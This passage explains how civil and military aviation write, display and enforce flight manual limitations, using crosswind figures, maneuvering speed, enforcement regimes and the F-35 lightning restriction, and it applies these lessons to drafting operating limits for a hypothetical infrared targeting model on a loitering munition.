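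The section an entry appears in affects how much freedom the user has. The FAA suggests that manufacturers state at the start of the procedures section that the procedures are guidance and that an airline may develop equivalent ones. An airline may not replace a limitation in this way. If the infrared model's range limit appeared only as a step in a procedure, a unit could reasonably replace it with its own method.

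The FAA discourages procedures in narrative form, because a crew reading paragraphs can miss a step or lose time. It prefers checklists.

Every page also has to show whether the FAA has approved it. Some manufacturers objected that "NOT FAA APPROVED" might look bad beside older manuals that left unapproved pages unmarked. The FAA will accept another clear phrase but not a blank, because a reader could assume that the approval on the cover sheet covers the unmarked page. Operators could likewise assume that the infrared model is approved for use in snow if its limits don't mention snow.

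Poor wording about automation is an old problem. A 1999 Federal Register notice listed known difficulties with autopilots, including insufficient flight manual wording on their capabilities and limitations. It also listed autopilots that might attempt maneuvers a pilot would not normally expect.

### Placards, markings and computerized manuals

Crews rarely have the manual open when they need a limit, so aircraft also display limits on instruments and on placards, which are small signs in the cockpit. Some limits also have a physical barrier. A manufacturer may prohibit a landing flap setting, except in emergencies, to meet noise requirements. The FAA then recommends a placard and a further device, such as a crushable guard over that part of the flap lever's travel. The guard stops a pilot from choosing the setting out of habit, but a pilot can push through it in an emergency.

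The infrared model's software could do something similar by hiding the label whenever the range or viewing angle was outside the limits. It could not do this for every limit, because the munition can measure its own height but may have no way to receive a new fog report from the nearest weather station.

Markings have to change when the limit changes. If a modification requires a lower maximum speed for an airplane, the FAA expects someone to reset the indicator markings and overspeed horns. If an authority cut the infrared model's range limit from 2,000 meters to 1,500 but the software kept showing labels out to 2,000, many operators would believe the labels beyond the new limit.

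A manufacturer may also replace the manual's performance charts with a computer program. Under the FAA draft, the program must not mark a result as FAA-approved if it has extrapolated past bounds agreed with the agency. Each printout should show the versions of the program and its data, the date, and the approval status of the result. Any unapproved change to the program or its output cancels the approval, even if the page is marked as approved. To detect such changes, the FAA suggests a self-check such as a checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. Crews do not use the program in the air, but they may carry its printouts.

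These rules would suit a mission planning program for the infrared model. A planner would enter the visibility and the background and get back the approved ranges. If the developer had a statistical formula that predicted a low error rate in an untested cell, the program could calculate that rate but would not be allowed to print the result as approved. The version number would also matter, because a unit with last year's network needs last year's limits.

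### "Maximum demonstrated crosswind"

A crosswind pushes a landing airplane sideways, so the pilot points the nose partly into the wind and straightens the airplane just before touchdown. Manuals commonly give a "maximum demonstrated crosswind", a phrase that has confused pilots for decades.

The figure comes from a test requirement. Section 25.237 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Wind velocities* tells the manufacturer to establish a crosswind "demonstrated to be safe for takeoff and landing" on a dry runway. The required value is

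required crosswind = the smaller of 25 knots and (the larger of 20 knots and 0.2 × V_SR0)

where V_SR0 is the reference stall speed in the landing configuration. If the invented jet stalls at 115 knots, the manufacturer has to demonstrate 23 knots. It may go higher, but nobody has to find the crosswind at which landing becomes unsafe. The requirement also gives no instruction on whether to count gusts.

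The published crosswind figure is the strongest crosswind that the manufacturer met and recorded in flight tests, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety. The recording typically runs from 100 feet above the airport until the airplane has slowed to taxi speed. The figure therefore depends partly on chance, and two identical airplanes could have different figures because one test team found a windier airport.

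A demonstrated crosswind value is a limit for some airplanes but not others. Under the FAA's draft guidance, a value that limits takeoff or landing belongs in the limitations section, and it may apply to only one operation, such as automatic landing. A value that limits neither may appear elsewhere in the manual. The same term can therefore refer to a limit in one manual and only to the wind recorded during testing in another.

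Some manuals make clear that the demonstrated crosswind is not a limit. The handbook for a 1980 Cessna 152, which AOPA's *Accident report bare minimums* quotes, adds that the value "is not considered to be limiting". Others are ambiguous. In slides for a seminar in Lima, Airbus described its demonstrated crosswind as "not considered as the limit", but another slide placed the figure in the limitations chapter of the crew manual. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a landing in which a Let L-410 turboprop lifted one main wheel and dropped the opposite wingtip to within about a meter of the runway. Its flight manual listed a demonstrated crosswind of 19.4 knots under "Performance Limitations", but the airline applied no crosswind limit, and its crews observed only a 45-knot wind limit for operations on the ground.

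Placards can add to the confusion. Airplanes certificated after May 3, 1962 must have a placard showing the demonstrated crosswind, according to the flight training site Boldmethod. A pilot could easily mistake that number for a limit. Boldmethod adds that most airlines, corporate flight departments and flight schools forbid their pilots to exceed the demonstrated value.

#### The landing at Hamburg

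On March 1, 2008, an Airbus A320 left Munich for Hamburg with 137 people on board. Its crew manual gave the maximum demonstrated crosswind for landing as 33 knots, gusting up to 38. Rosenkrans (2013) recounts the flight in *Strong Gusty Crosswinds*, based on the report by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

The crew planned to land on runway 23, which points roughly toward 230 degrees. The crosswind is the part of the wind that blows at a right angle to the runway:

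crosswind = wind speed × sin(angle between wind and runway)

Applied to the winds the crew received, the formula gives these values in knots for runway 23 and for runway 33, the alternative:

| Wind report | Runway 23, steady / gust | Runway 33, steady / gust |
|---|---|---|
| In cruise: 280° at 23, gusting 37 | 18 / 28 | 18 / 28 |
| On the approach: 300° at 33, gusting 47 | 31 / 44 | 17 / 24 |
| Last before touchdown: 290° at 27, gusting 49 | 23 / 42 | 17 / 31 |

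While the aircraft was in cruise, the two runways were equally good, and runway 23 had an instrument landing system. By the approach, the steady crosswind on runway 23 was still below 33 knots, but the gusts were well above 38. The wind was therefore within the demonstrated value only if the crew didn't count gusts.

The captain asked how many flights were abandoning their landings. The controller answered that half of them had in the last ten minutes, and offered an approach to runway 33. The captain chose to try runway 23 first.

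The copilot was flying the A320. As she crossed the start of the runway, she pressed the left rudder pedal to straighten the airplane and moved her control stick to the right to counter the wind. The airplane touched down on its left wheels and bounced. She applied full right stick, but the airplane rolled 23 degrees to the left, and the left wingtip hit the runway. The crew climbed away and landed safely on runway 33, unaware that the wing had touched the ground.

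The wording of the manual was only one of several causes. When the left wheels first touched, the flight control software switched to its ground mode, which halved how far full stick moved the roll controls. Pilots did not know this. The BFU found no significant gusts while the copilot was straightening the airplane. But it thought that abandoning the approach would have been reasonable given the reported wind, and that the captain had not reasoned this way because he did not regard the demonstrated crosswind as a limit. It listed the undefined term and its misleading description among the systemic causes.

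#### How other pilots and airlines read the figure

The BFU then surveyed 81 pilots from five airlines. Fifty percent called the demonstrated crosswind a limit, 47 percent called it guidance, and 3 percent did not know. The bureau also asked whether they could land in wind gusting to 40 knots when the demonstrated value was 33 knots gusting 38. Thirty-six percent said they could not. Forty percent said they would land if they judged the gusts operationally unimportant, and another 20 percent said they would land because they counted only the steady wind.

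Airlines were not much more consistent. The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR surveyed 115 operators and received 36 replies, so its percentages describe a small, self-selected group. About 83 percent of respondents treated their crosswind values as hard limits. A third left gusts out of the values, and some let the captain decide whether to include gusts. Gerard van Es of NLR told Rosenkrans that manufacturers also derive crosswind values in different ways and that real hard limits are very rare.

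NLR also found that more than half of a set of crosswind accidents and incidents had happened in winds weaker than the demonstrated value. An airplane can therefore have an accident or incident in winds well below that value, often because the pilot used the wrong technique. The finding doesn't prove that the demonstrated values were too high, because most landings take place in weaker winds.

Even when a wind limit is a clear number, crews can choose which reading to compare it with if the manual doesn't specify how to measure the wind. Pilots normally receive a two-minute average, but some airports also give instantaneous readings. Van Es described a pilot who asked for instantaneous readings every ten seconds until one fell below the company limit, then landed and ran off the runway. In 2022 a business jet at Aspen, Colorado, started its takeoff after a single instantaneous report of 10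 knots, which matched its maximum tailwind. The wind was gusting, the nose would not lift, and the jet overran the runway, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation board.

NLR recommended adding the whole gust to the crosswind, as if it blew straight across the runway. For the approach report at Hamburg, this gives 31 + (47 − 33), or 45 knots, which is clearly above 38 knots.

EASA's *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014) encouraged manufacturers to specify whether their demonstrated values include gusts. It also suggested that airlines consider publishing their own limits, based on the demonstrated value where the manual sets no stricter limit. None of this was mandatory. Van Es had predicted this, saying that changing the regulations would be "a step too far".

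A targeting model's manual could repeat the mistake by saying, "The model has been tested in visibility down to 1 kilometer." One operator would read 1 kilometer as a limit, and another would read it as the lowest visibility that occurred during testing. Leaving a demonstrated value open is somewhat more defensible in aviation, because a pilot can feel an airplane becoming harder to control and abandon the landing. The infrared model's error rate can rise sharply without any sign on the screen. Its demonstrated values should therefore become limits, unless the authority has a specific reason to exempt one and the manual states that it is not a limit.

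### Maneuvering speed

The maneuvering speed is a limit that pilots obeyed but misunderstood. It is the speed below which a pilot may apply full control, and the belief that it protects the airplane from any control input has a sound basis in one special case. When a pilot pulls up hard, the wings can produce only so much lift before they stall, and that maximum grows with the square of the speed. The highest load the wings can generate, as a multiple of the airplane's weight, is

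n = (V ÷ V_S)²

where V is the speed and V_S is the stall speed in level flight. Suppose the invented jet stalls at 140 knots with its flaps up, and its structure is designed for 2.5 times its weight. At 221 knots, n is 2.5. At any lower speed the wings stall before the pull-up can overload them.

The tail fin has no such protection from the rudder. If the pilot presses the right pedal, the rudder pushes the tail left and the nose swings right. The air then strikes the fin from the left and pushes it back to the right, so the two forces partly cancel. If the pilot now presses the left pedal all the way, the rudder also pushes the tail right, and the forces add.

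In an invented example, full rudder puts 60 percent of the limit load on the fin, where the limit load is the highest load that designers expect in service. At the peak of the swing, the sideways airflow puts 90 percent on the fin in the other direction. The net load is then 30 percent if the pilot holds the pedal, 90 percent if the pilot releases it, and 150 percent if the pilot reverses it. Designers don't have to show that the structure can withstand more than 150 percent. Another reversal starts from a larger swing and can break the fin, even if the airplane never exceeds its maneuvering speed.

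American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York on November 12, 2001, behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. The first officer, who was flying, responded with a rapid series of alternating full left and right rudder inputs. The airplane was flying at about 250 knots, below its maneuvering speed. The fin broke off, and the airplane crashed into a neighborhood in Queens, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

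The NTSB concluded in 2004 that the fin had met its design requirements and had failed under about twice its limit load. It blamed the first officer's unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs, and cited the sensitivity of the A300-600's rudder system and the airline's training program as contributing factors. It also found that many pilots misunderstood how much structural protection the maneuvering speed gives, and it asked the FAA to correct the regulations and guidance. It did not establish that the first officer had been relying on that speed.

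The flight manual rule, 14 CFR 25.1583(a)(3), used to require a statement that pilots should confine full use of the rudder and ailerons to speeds below the maneuvering speed. The statement was correct, but readers could easily and wrongly conclude from it that any use of the controls was safe below that speed. The FAA changed the rule in 2010 with Amendment 25-130 and revised its manual guidance to match in 2012. Manuals must now explain, where this applies to the design, that pilots should avoid rapid and large alternating inputs, and full inputs in more than one axis at once, because they may break the structure "at any speed, including below the maneuvering speed".

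The new statement still uses "should", although the FAA's draft recommends "must" and "prohibited" for limitations. Presumably the agency did not want to forbid large control inputs that a pilot might need to recover from an upset. The FAA has since added a design rule, section 25.353, which protects even pilots who never read the statement by requiring new airliners with powered rudders to withstand a full pedal input followed by one full reversal.

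Operators of the infrared model could misread its limits in the same way, taking "Do not use the label beyond 2,000 meters" to mean "the label is right within 2,000 meters". An operator might also circle a bus, see the label "tracked armor" ten times, and count ten confirmations. If the network is reacting to the same warm patch on every pass, the ten labels provide little more evidence than one.

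### A limitations page for the infrared model

Suppose the developer has improved the model, and it has passed the 299-trial test in 10 of the 72 cells. All ten are over open ground. The authority has accepted these cells and rejected the rest. The page it issues might look like this:

**LIMITATIONS: vehicle label, model version 4.2. Approved, revision 1.**

**These entries list every approved use. Any other use is prohibited.**

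| Subject | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The unit must use model 4.2 only with camera type K, software 7. | Tests used no other combination |
| Use of the label | The operator must identify the vehicle independently before starting an attack. | Condition of approval |
| Visibility and range | The operator must keep within the range table below. | Cell tests, plus margin for weather reports |
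| Viewing angle | The operator must view the vehicle from 10 to 60 degrees below the horizontal. | Failed above 60 degrees; not tested below 10 |
| Ground | The operator must use the label only on open ground, meaning no building or group of trees within 100 meters of the vehicle. | Failed on built-up or wooded ground |
| Snow and rain | Use is prohibited over snow-covered ground and in falling rain or snow. | Not tested |
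| Place and season | The planner must assign missions only in Region A, from May to September. | Not tested elsewhere or in other months |
| Farm and building machinery | The planner must exclude areas where reports place combine harvesters or bulldozers. | Harvesters not tested; high error rate on bulldozers |

| Visibility in the latest report from the nearest station | Permitted range |
|---|---|
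| No report in the past hour | Use prohibited |
| Below 2.6 km | Use prohibited |
| 2.6 km to below 6.5 km | 500 to 1,000 m |
| 6.5 km or more | 500 to 2,000 m |

**WARNING: The label can be wrong inside these limits. Repeated labels on one vehicle do not confirm each other.**

"Performance may degrade in poor visibility" is true, but it would be a poor replacement for the range table because one operator may take poor visibility to mean 5 kilometers and another 500 meters. It also describes a shortcoming without requiring any action, so it would not qualify as a limitation under the FAA's rules.

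An operator has to decide whether to use the label, and an exact limit at least gives every operator the same answer. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, since the model's error rate doesn't jump at exactly 2.6 kilometers, and readers may infer that the developer knows more than it does. The vague sentence avoids that problem, but the performance section can address it by showing how the measured error rate changes with visibility.

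The figures in the range table already include the margin. The lowest approved cell starts at a true visibility of 2 kilometers, and the 30 percent allowance for weather reports raises that to 2.6. The same allowance raises the next boundary from 5 kilometers to 6.5. Operators should not have to do this calculation themselves, since some would forget it and others might apply the margin twice.

The table also combines visibility with range. If the page listed visibility of "at least 2.6 kilometers" and range of "no more than 2,000 meters" separately, an operator could work at both limits at once, a combination the authority had rejected. Pilots made a similar mistake when they assumed that full control in one axis allowed full control in two.

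The drafter also has to check the entries against the munition's software. With the software's 12-pixel minimum, a 7-meter vehicle seen from the side gets no label beyond about 2,330 meters. If the page permitted 3,000 meters, operators would expect labels that never appeared and might conclude that the munition was broken.

#### Conditions nobody tested

The statement at the top of the page covers any condition the page doesn't list, and the entries on snow, place and season repeat it for conditions that operators are likely to meet. A careful reader wouldn't need the repetition, but an operator in December, with a clear sky and reported visibility of 10 kilometers, might check only the range table.

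Such bans work only for conditions that someone can recognize. No operator could obey an entry that prohibited "all scenes unlike the test images". Warm concrete remains a gap for the same reason, since a disused airstrip with no buildings or trees nearby counts as open ground on this page.

Commanders may object that the page prohibits far more than it permits, and that some of the prohibited uses would be perfectly safe. They may well be right that some are safe. The origin column helps because it separates conditions in which the model failed from conditions that nobody tried. New tests might quickly extend the permitted period to October, while use over built-up ground would probably require a better model. The column would also be useful to an enemy, so the copy that operators carry might have to omit it.

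#### Trying the page on its readers

The BFU surveyed pilots after the wingtip had hit the runway. An authority could survey crews before it issues the limits page. The FAA already wants manufacturers to verify, before certification, that their procedures can be carried out in operation.

The authority could give the page to 20 operators who had no part in the tests and ask them to decide a few cases. In one, the station reports visibility of 2.4 kilometers, but the vehicle looks sharp on the screen at 800 meters. In another, reported visibility is 5 kilometers and the vehicle is 1,800 meters away. The page prohibits using the label in both cases. If six of the 20 operators would use it in the second, they probably saw the 2,000-meter figure and missed the row above it, and the drafter should change the table before anyone flies with it.

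## How civil and military aviation make limits binding

A crew can understand a limit and still exceed it to save time or finish a mission. Civil aviation discourages this with laws, cockpit equipment and recorded flight data. It also has a regulator that neither owns the airplane nor profits from the flight. In military aviation, the same government buys the aircraft, sets the limits and orders the crew to fly.

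### The civil chain of duties

Part 25 requires the manufacturer to set the limits, the FAA approves them in the flight manual, and section 91.9 makes them binding on anyone who operates the airplane. The eCFR text also requires a US-registered aircraft to carry its approved manual or an accepted substitute.

The section contains one exception, for certain helicopters. A helicopter that loses power when it is low and slow may not have the height or speed to land safely, so its manual prohibits some combinations of height and speed. At a heliport built over water, the pilot may pass briefly through the prohibited range during takeoff or landing if this happens over water where the helicopter could safely ditch and the helicopter is amphibious or has flotation gear.

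Operators with other reasons to exceed a limit must get permission first. A company delivering a small airplane across an ocean, for example, can apply for a special flight permit to take off above the maximum weight. The extra weight is limited to fuel, the tanks to hold it and navigation equipment.

### Fines, suspensions and prison

The FAA can fine a pilot who breaks the rules, or suspend or revoke the pilot's license. Before imposing a fine, it must notify the pilot and let them answer the charge. The pilot may then appeal to the NTSB, and under the FAA's procedures the appeal puts the fine on hold. Congress gave the NTSB this role for pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repairmen, as the FAA explained when it adopted matching rules in 2004. So if the pilot appeals, the agency that approved the limit doesn't make the final decision on whether the pilot broke it.

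A manufacturer that knowingly leaves certain safety-critical information out of a flight manual can also face a penalty of up to $1,181,581, according to a penalty table from the FAA (2024). Congress created this penalty after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involving flight control software that pilots' manuals had not described.

In February 2005, a Challenger 600 business jet failed to lift off at Teterboro, New Jersey, crossed a highway and hit a warehouse, though everyone on board survived. The NTSB found that the jet's center of gravity was well forward of the takeoff limit. Prosecutors charged that the charter company, Platinum Jet Management, had been filling its jets with fuel where it was cheap, which moved the center of gravity past the limit, and had concealed this in its records. In 2010 a jury convicted the company's president of crimes that included endangering the safety of aircraft,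 and the judge imposed a 30-month prison sentence.

More often, an airline pays a settlement. In 2009 Southwest Airlines agreed to pay $7.5 million, down from the $10.2 million the FAA first proposed, for flying 46 Boeing 737s without the inspections for fuselage cracks that an airworthiness directive required. FAA inspectors told Congress that their supervisor had let Southwest keep flying the jets after it disclosed the lapse. The FAA was legally independent of the airline, but its local office had become too friendly with the company. The case concerned maintenance, but the same problem could weaken enforcement of flight manual limits.

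### The emergency exception

Section 91.3(b) lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule in part 91 during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Section 91.9 is in part 91, so the exception covers the flight manual's limits.

Suppose the invented jet takes off at 175,000 pounds and its maximum landing weight is 150,000. Burning 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, it would have to fly for two and a half hours to be light enough to land. If the cabin fills with smoke after ten minutes, the captain may land at once, more than 20,000 pounds over the limit. This emergency exception would not cover another overweight landing that afternoon to keep the airline on schedule.

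A pilot who uses the exception has to send the FAA a written report only if the agency asks for one. A separate rule requires airline captains to report within ten days of returning to their home base. The lighter requirement for private pilots probably makes them less hesitant to break a limit when they should, but the FAA may never learn of a deviation that nobody else noticed.

### Warnings, protection and recorded data

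Part 25 requires jets to have an alarm with a distinctive sound that goes off whenever the speed exceeds the VMO limit by more than 6 knots or the MMO limit by more than 0.01. On the invented jet, with VMO at its highest permitted value, the alarm has to sound above 346 knots, which leaves the crew a margin of 44 knots to react before the jet reaches its design dive speed.

The overspeed protection that complicates dive tests is one part of flight-envelope protection, software that changes or blocks a pilot's command near a limit. On an Airbus A320 with its flaps up, the computers normally keep the load between −1 and 2.5 times the airplane's weight and the bank angle within 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also prevent a stall. On a Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them.

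Pilots have argued for decades about whether a hard limit is safer than one they can override. Those who want an override often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew's recovery put roughly 5 g on a structure designed for a limit load of 2.5 g, and the damaged airplane landed safely. Software that enforced a hard limit might have kept the crew from pulling out in time, but it would probably also have stopped the airplane from rolling over.

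Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor data. In 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight computers reacted as if the airplane were about to stall and pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Airliner protection software also cannot stop a crew from taking off with badly loaded cargo or landing in too much crosswind.

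Hiding the infrared model's label beyond the range limit would be a hard limit. A softer limit could reveal the label after the operator pressed a second button, and record the press.

Airlines also look for exceedances in recorded flight data. Their software compares each flight's speeds, bank angles and descent rates with set thresholds, and analysts examine the flights that crossed one. If the FAA has approved the monitoring program, its *Investigative and Enforcement Procedures* bar it from using the data to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Some careless flying therefore goes unpunished, but the airline may discover that its crews keep extending the flaps at too high an airspeed on the approach to one airport, and can change the procedure before anything breaks.

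A crew that exceeds a structural limit, as in an overspeed or a hard landing, must also record it in the maintenance log. Mechanics then do the inspection that the maintenance manual requires for that event before the airplane flies again. The airline therefore loses time and money even if the FAA takes no action.

Recording would be harder for the infrared model because the munition destroys its own camera and computer when it attacks. It would have to transmit the image, the label and the range before impact, and enemy jamming could block the transmission.

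### Military flight clearances

Section 91.9 applies only to civil aircraft. US defense policy requires an airworthiness authority to approve a military aircraft before it flies, and each service has its own authority.

#### The US Navy

The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) buys and supports aircraft for the Navy and Marine Corps, and its commander is also their airworthiness authority. Under a NAVAIR process manual (2016), the commander delegates the daily work to one directorate, AIR-4.0P, which issues the flight clearances for all naval aircraft, including drones. Even a drone bought outside the regular acquisition programs needs a clearance, according to a briefing by AIRWorks, a Navy office.

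A permanent clearance is usually a NATOPS (Naval Air Training and Operating Procedures Standardization) manual, which contains an aircraft's procedures, limits and training requirements. A companion manual covers its weapons and mission systems. A squadron that wants to fly outside these limits needs an interim clearance from the directorate or someone it has authorized, and the squadron's commander can't issue one. If several clearances apply to an aircraft, the crew must observe the most restrictive set of limits.

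The directorate can also restrict an aircraft temporarily while engineers work on a problem. The message to the fleet should explain the restriction and state the conditions for lifting it. A squadron that knows those conditions has less reason to think the restriction is arbitrary.

Engineers determine the limits and the risk for a clearance, and operational commanders decide whether the mission justifies flying. The clearance itself doesn't order or authorize a flight. If the engineers rate a risk "high" or "serious", an official has to accept it and the fleet or test unit that will fly the aircraft has to concur.

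NAVAIR also specifies that a clearance does not guarantee that a system "will perform its intended function". A loitering munition that flies safely could therefore hold a valid clearance even if its model labels every bus as a tank. Some changes to the model might still trigger a review under the clearance process. A change to the information shown to an operator requires a review if it could affect the release or use of a weapon, and a "tracked armor" label would seem to qualify.

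#### The US Air Force

The Air Force gives the task to a Technical Airworthiness Authority, who can delegate it to senior engineers. Under the Air Force Test Center's *AFTCI62-602* (2020), for instance, the center's director of engineering manages the process as a delegated authority. Each approval records that engineers assessed the aircraft against the required standards and describes the remaining risk.

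An aircraft that fails some of the standards may still fly if a senior enough official accepts the risk. *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation* (Gilmore, 2013) documents one example, the early F-35A fighter. Gilmore directed operational testing for the Pentagon from an office outside the program that was buying the jet.

The Air Force found eight areas in which the F-35A did not meet the certification criteria, and rated each risk "serious". Engineers had not fully tested the ejection seat. The parachute had no automatic release to keep an unconscious pilot from drowning. The jet had no qualified protection against lightning. The program executive officer for aircraft, a senior acquisition official, had to accept these risks before the service could issue a flight release.

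Some of the eight would have counted as "high" without the service's precautions, and the Air Force's top acquisition official would then have had to accept them. The main precautions, using only very experienced pilots and flying very little, were sensible, but they also lowered the rank of the person who had to sign. At either level, that person's main job was to acquire aircraft.

The Air Force released the F-35 in stages. From March 2012, only pilots who had already qualified on it in testing could fly it at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. In July the Air Force allowed student training, with a second aircraft flying alongside and a telephone link to the manufacturer's engineers. It did not change the eight risk ratings.

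Gilmore's office wanted the program to resolve six safety deficiencies before the training evaluation began, and it recommended delaying the evaluation until the jet had some combat capability. The evaluation started on September 10 anyway, and by the end of October the program had resolved one of the six deficiencies. All four students completed the course, but this provides little evidence about the risk because the group was small, the pilots were experienced, and each flew six flights in unusually good weather.

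The limits also gave students more to monitor in the cockpit. Students had to stay below 5 g, avoid cloud and darkness, and make no rapid stick or rudder movements. If they descended faster than 6,000 feet per minute, they had to level off for four minutes within a certain altitude band. One student's main safety concern was that monitoring all these limits left less attention for spotting other aircraft. If an authority sets ten separate limits on the infrared model, monitoring them could likewise distract the operator from looking at the vehicle.

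#### The UK Release to Service

Britain separated its military aviation regulator from its military commands after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review severely criticized the safety work on the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in 2010.

The limits for a British military aircraft are in its Release to Service. A July 2025 draft of the governing rule, in the Military Aviation Authority (MAA)'s *Release To Service and Equipment Not Basic to the Air System* (2025), divides the work of setting them. An engineering official called the Type Airworthiness Authority assembles the evidence and recommends limits. A separate Release to Service Authority checks the safety case and issues the limits on behalf of the head of the service. The MAA audits the recommendation for every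 new type of aircraft. Issue 9 of the rule followed in November, according to the MAA's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1300* (2014), which the MAA keeps up to date.

The limits remain binding in combat. An older edition, MAA's *RA 1300*, applied them "from peacetime training to war", and the 2025 draft replaces "war" with all operational activities. Instead of letting commanders ignore a limit in wartime, the rule provides two kinds of special clearance:

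| | Operational Emergency Clearance | Clearance with Limited Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The use probably carries more risk to life than the aircraft's safety target allows | The evidence is incomplete, but on balance the risk appears to meet the target |
| Permitted circumstances | Actual or potential enemy action, another life-threatening emergency, training for these, or contingency planning | Any use the clearance covers |
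| Who decides | The Release to Service Authority authorizes it; a senior commander must then enable it for a stated activity and period | The Release to Service Authority |
| Review | At least every 12 months | At least every 12 months, normally with a five-year maximum |

The commander in the first column is the Operating Duty Holder, who is responsible for the risk to life in that type of flying. This officer can refuse an emergency clearance but can't create one alone. If the evidence for a whole aircraft is incomplete, the Secretary of State for Defence has to authorize the clearance.

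The draft also has a category called "switch-on only". Crews may operate equipment in this category in flight but may not rely on it for anything. An air force could use this status to collect results from a new targeting model on real missions, as long as crews actually disregarded its labels.

#### How independent the authorities are

| System | Who issues the limits | Who may allow flight outside them | Separation from the program and the commander |
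|---|---|---|---|
| US civil | FAA | FAA in advance; the pilot in an emergency | Separate from manufacturer and airline |
| US Navy | AIR-4.0P | AIR-4.0P or its agents, by interim clearance | Outside the fleet's chain of command, but inside the command that buys the aircraft |
| US Air Force | Technical Airworthiness Authority or a delegate | The same authority, after acquisition officials accept any serious or high risk | Engineers make the assessment; acquisition officials accept the risk |
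| UK | Release to Service Authority | The same authority, with a senior commander for emergency clearances | Inside the service; the MAA audits from outside it but within the ministry |

When the authority stays inside the military, its engineers can see classified test results and can probably answer an urgent request from a unit at war faster than an outside agency could. But they work for an organization that has promised to deliver the aircraft, and a delay can embarrass their superiors. The Navy and the British deal with this partly by separating the people who set the limits from those who fly the missions. In all three arrangements, the final decision stays inside the defense ministry, whereas a pilot in civil aviation can appeal to the NTSB.

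### The F-35 lightning restriction

The F-35 has twice been under orders to stay 25 nautical miles away from lightning, both times because of problems with the system that pumps nitrogen-enriched air into its fuel tanks. The system is meant to keep oxygen in the tanks too low for a lightning strike to make the fuel vapor explode.

DOT&E's *F-35 JSF* reports that in 2009 tests, the jet's fuel tank inerting system could not keep oxygen low enough during some critical parts of a simulated mission. The F-35 was then barred from operating within 25 nautical miles of lightning, and the limit covered maintenance on the ground as well as flight. That radius encloses about 1,960 square nautical miles, so a single storm could close a base and its training ranges. Aviation Week's *F-35 Chief Hopeful Of Lifting Lightning Storm Restrictions* attributes the restriction partly to a 2006 effort to save weight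 on the F-35B, the version that can land vertically. The Pentagon's testers called the restriction unacceptable for combat or combat training, according to *Lightning a Threat to JSF; Cutting Weight Erodes Safety*. The program redesigned the system and cleared the jet to fly near lightning in 2014.

#### A second restriction in 2020

In June 2020, maintainers at Hill Air Force Base in Utah found a damaged nitrogen tube in an F-35A, the Air Force's version of the jet. Further inspections found damaged tubes in 14 of 24 jets. Deliveries stopped on June 2 and resumed on June 23, after the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, determined that the damage occurred in service. Unit commanders were advised to keep their pilots well away from storms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Lightning for F-35A Lightnings Until Further Notice*.

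The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the jet's purchase for the Pentagon, issued the order following Lockheed's lead, as Space War's *F-35 restricted from flying in lightning over fuel system issue* reported. The restriction therefore came from the two organizations with the most to lose from it. They had inspection results that were hard to dismiss, and they acted within weeks.

Outsiders could not easily judge compliance. On August 3, 2021, lightning hit an F-35A in flight and damaged its canopy and body panels. The pilot may still have obeyed the limit, since storms can build quickly around an aircraft already in the air. By late January 2022, F-35 units had reported 15 damaging strikes, or about one for every 30,000 flight hours, according to Military Times' *Air Force to upgrade F-35A gas tanks to weather lightning strikes* (2022). Units had to report a strike only if it caused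 a reportable mishap, so nobody knew the total.

The program office pointed out that none of the 15 strikes had affected a pilot's ability to fly safely, and concluded that the jet was more resilient than expected. The zero-failure rule gives a less comforting result. Treated as 15 independent trials, the strikes show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of losing the jet in a damaging strike is below

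1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18 percent

Even that bound applies to the mix of jets that lightning happened to hit. The figure of 15 included the F-35B and the Navy's F-35C, which did not have the tube problem, so the strikes are even weaker evidence about an F-35A with a broken tube.

#### A fix that was not good enough

In November 2021 the program began replacing the tubes and fittings with stronger ones to better withstand vibration. New software would warn the pilot if the system was deteriorating. The office hoped to clear the first modified jet by July 2022 and the others as their parts arrived, with the last upgrades due by the end of 2025. For a time, modified and unmodified F-35As would have had different limits. British rules provide for this with separate printed limits for each.

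After assessing the changes, the office recommended keeping the restriction because of "additional findings" that it would not describe. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon won’t lift F-35A lightning restrictions after hardware and software fix* reported that the office had no timeline for lifting it. This is the best evidence in the case that a program office can hold to a limit against its own interests, because it decided the fix was insufficient even though it had publicly named a target date and the modification was already going into the fleet. But outsiders could not check whether the decision was right, because the office did not disclose the findings behind it.

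Another F-35A limit was easier to enforce. From 2015 the Air Force barred pilots who weighed less than 136 pounds, because ejecting in part of the flight envelope might injure them. A squadron could check this by weighing pilots before assigning them. The Air Force removed the limit after testing three modifications, including a switch that slightly delays the parachute at high speed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force to release F-35 weight restrictions*.

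#### Lifted or reduced

The lightning restriction ended on March 19, 2024, after almost four years. The program office credited a stronger hardware design and new software, which engineers had tested in the laboratory and in flight. It confirmed the date to Losey (2024, *F-35A Lightning cleared to fly in lightning for first time*) but would not disclose how the fix worked or how many jets had received it.

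Officials described the change differently. The program office said the Pentagon had lifted the restriction. Air Combat Command, which prepares Air Force fighter units for combat, said "the distance restriction was reduced", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears F-35 to fly in lightning after years-long hold* (2024). The second description suggests that some minimum distance may have remained, and a pilot would need to know which description was correct.

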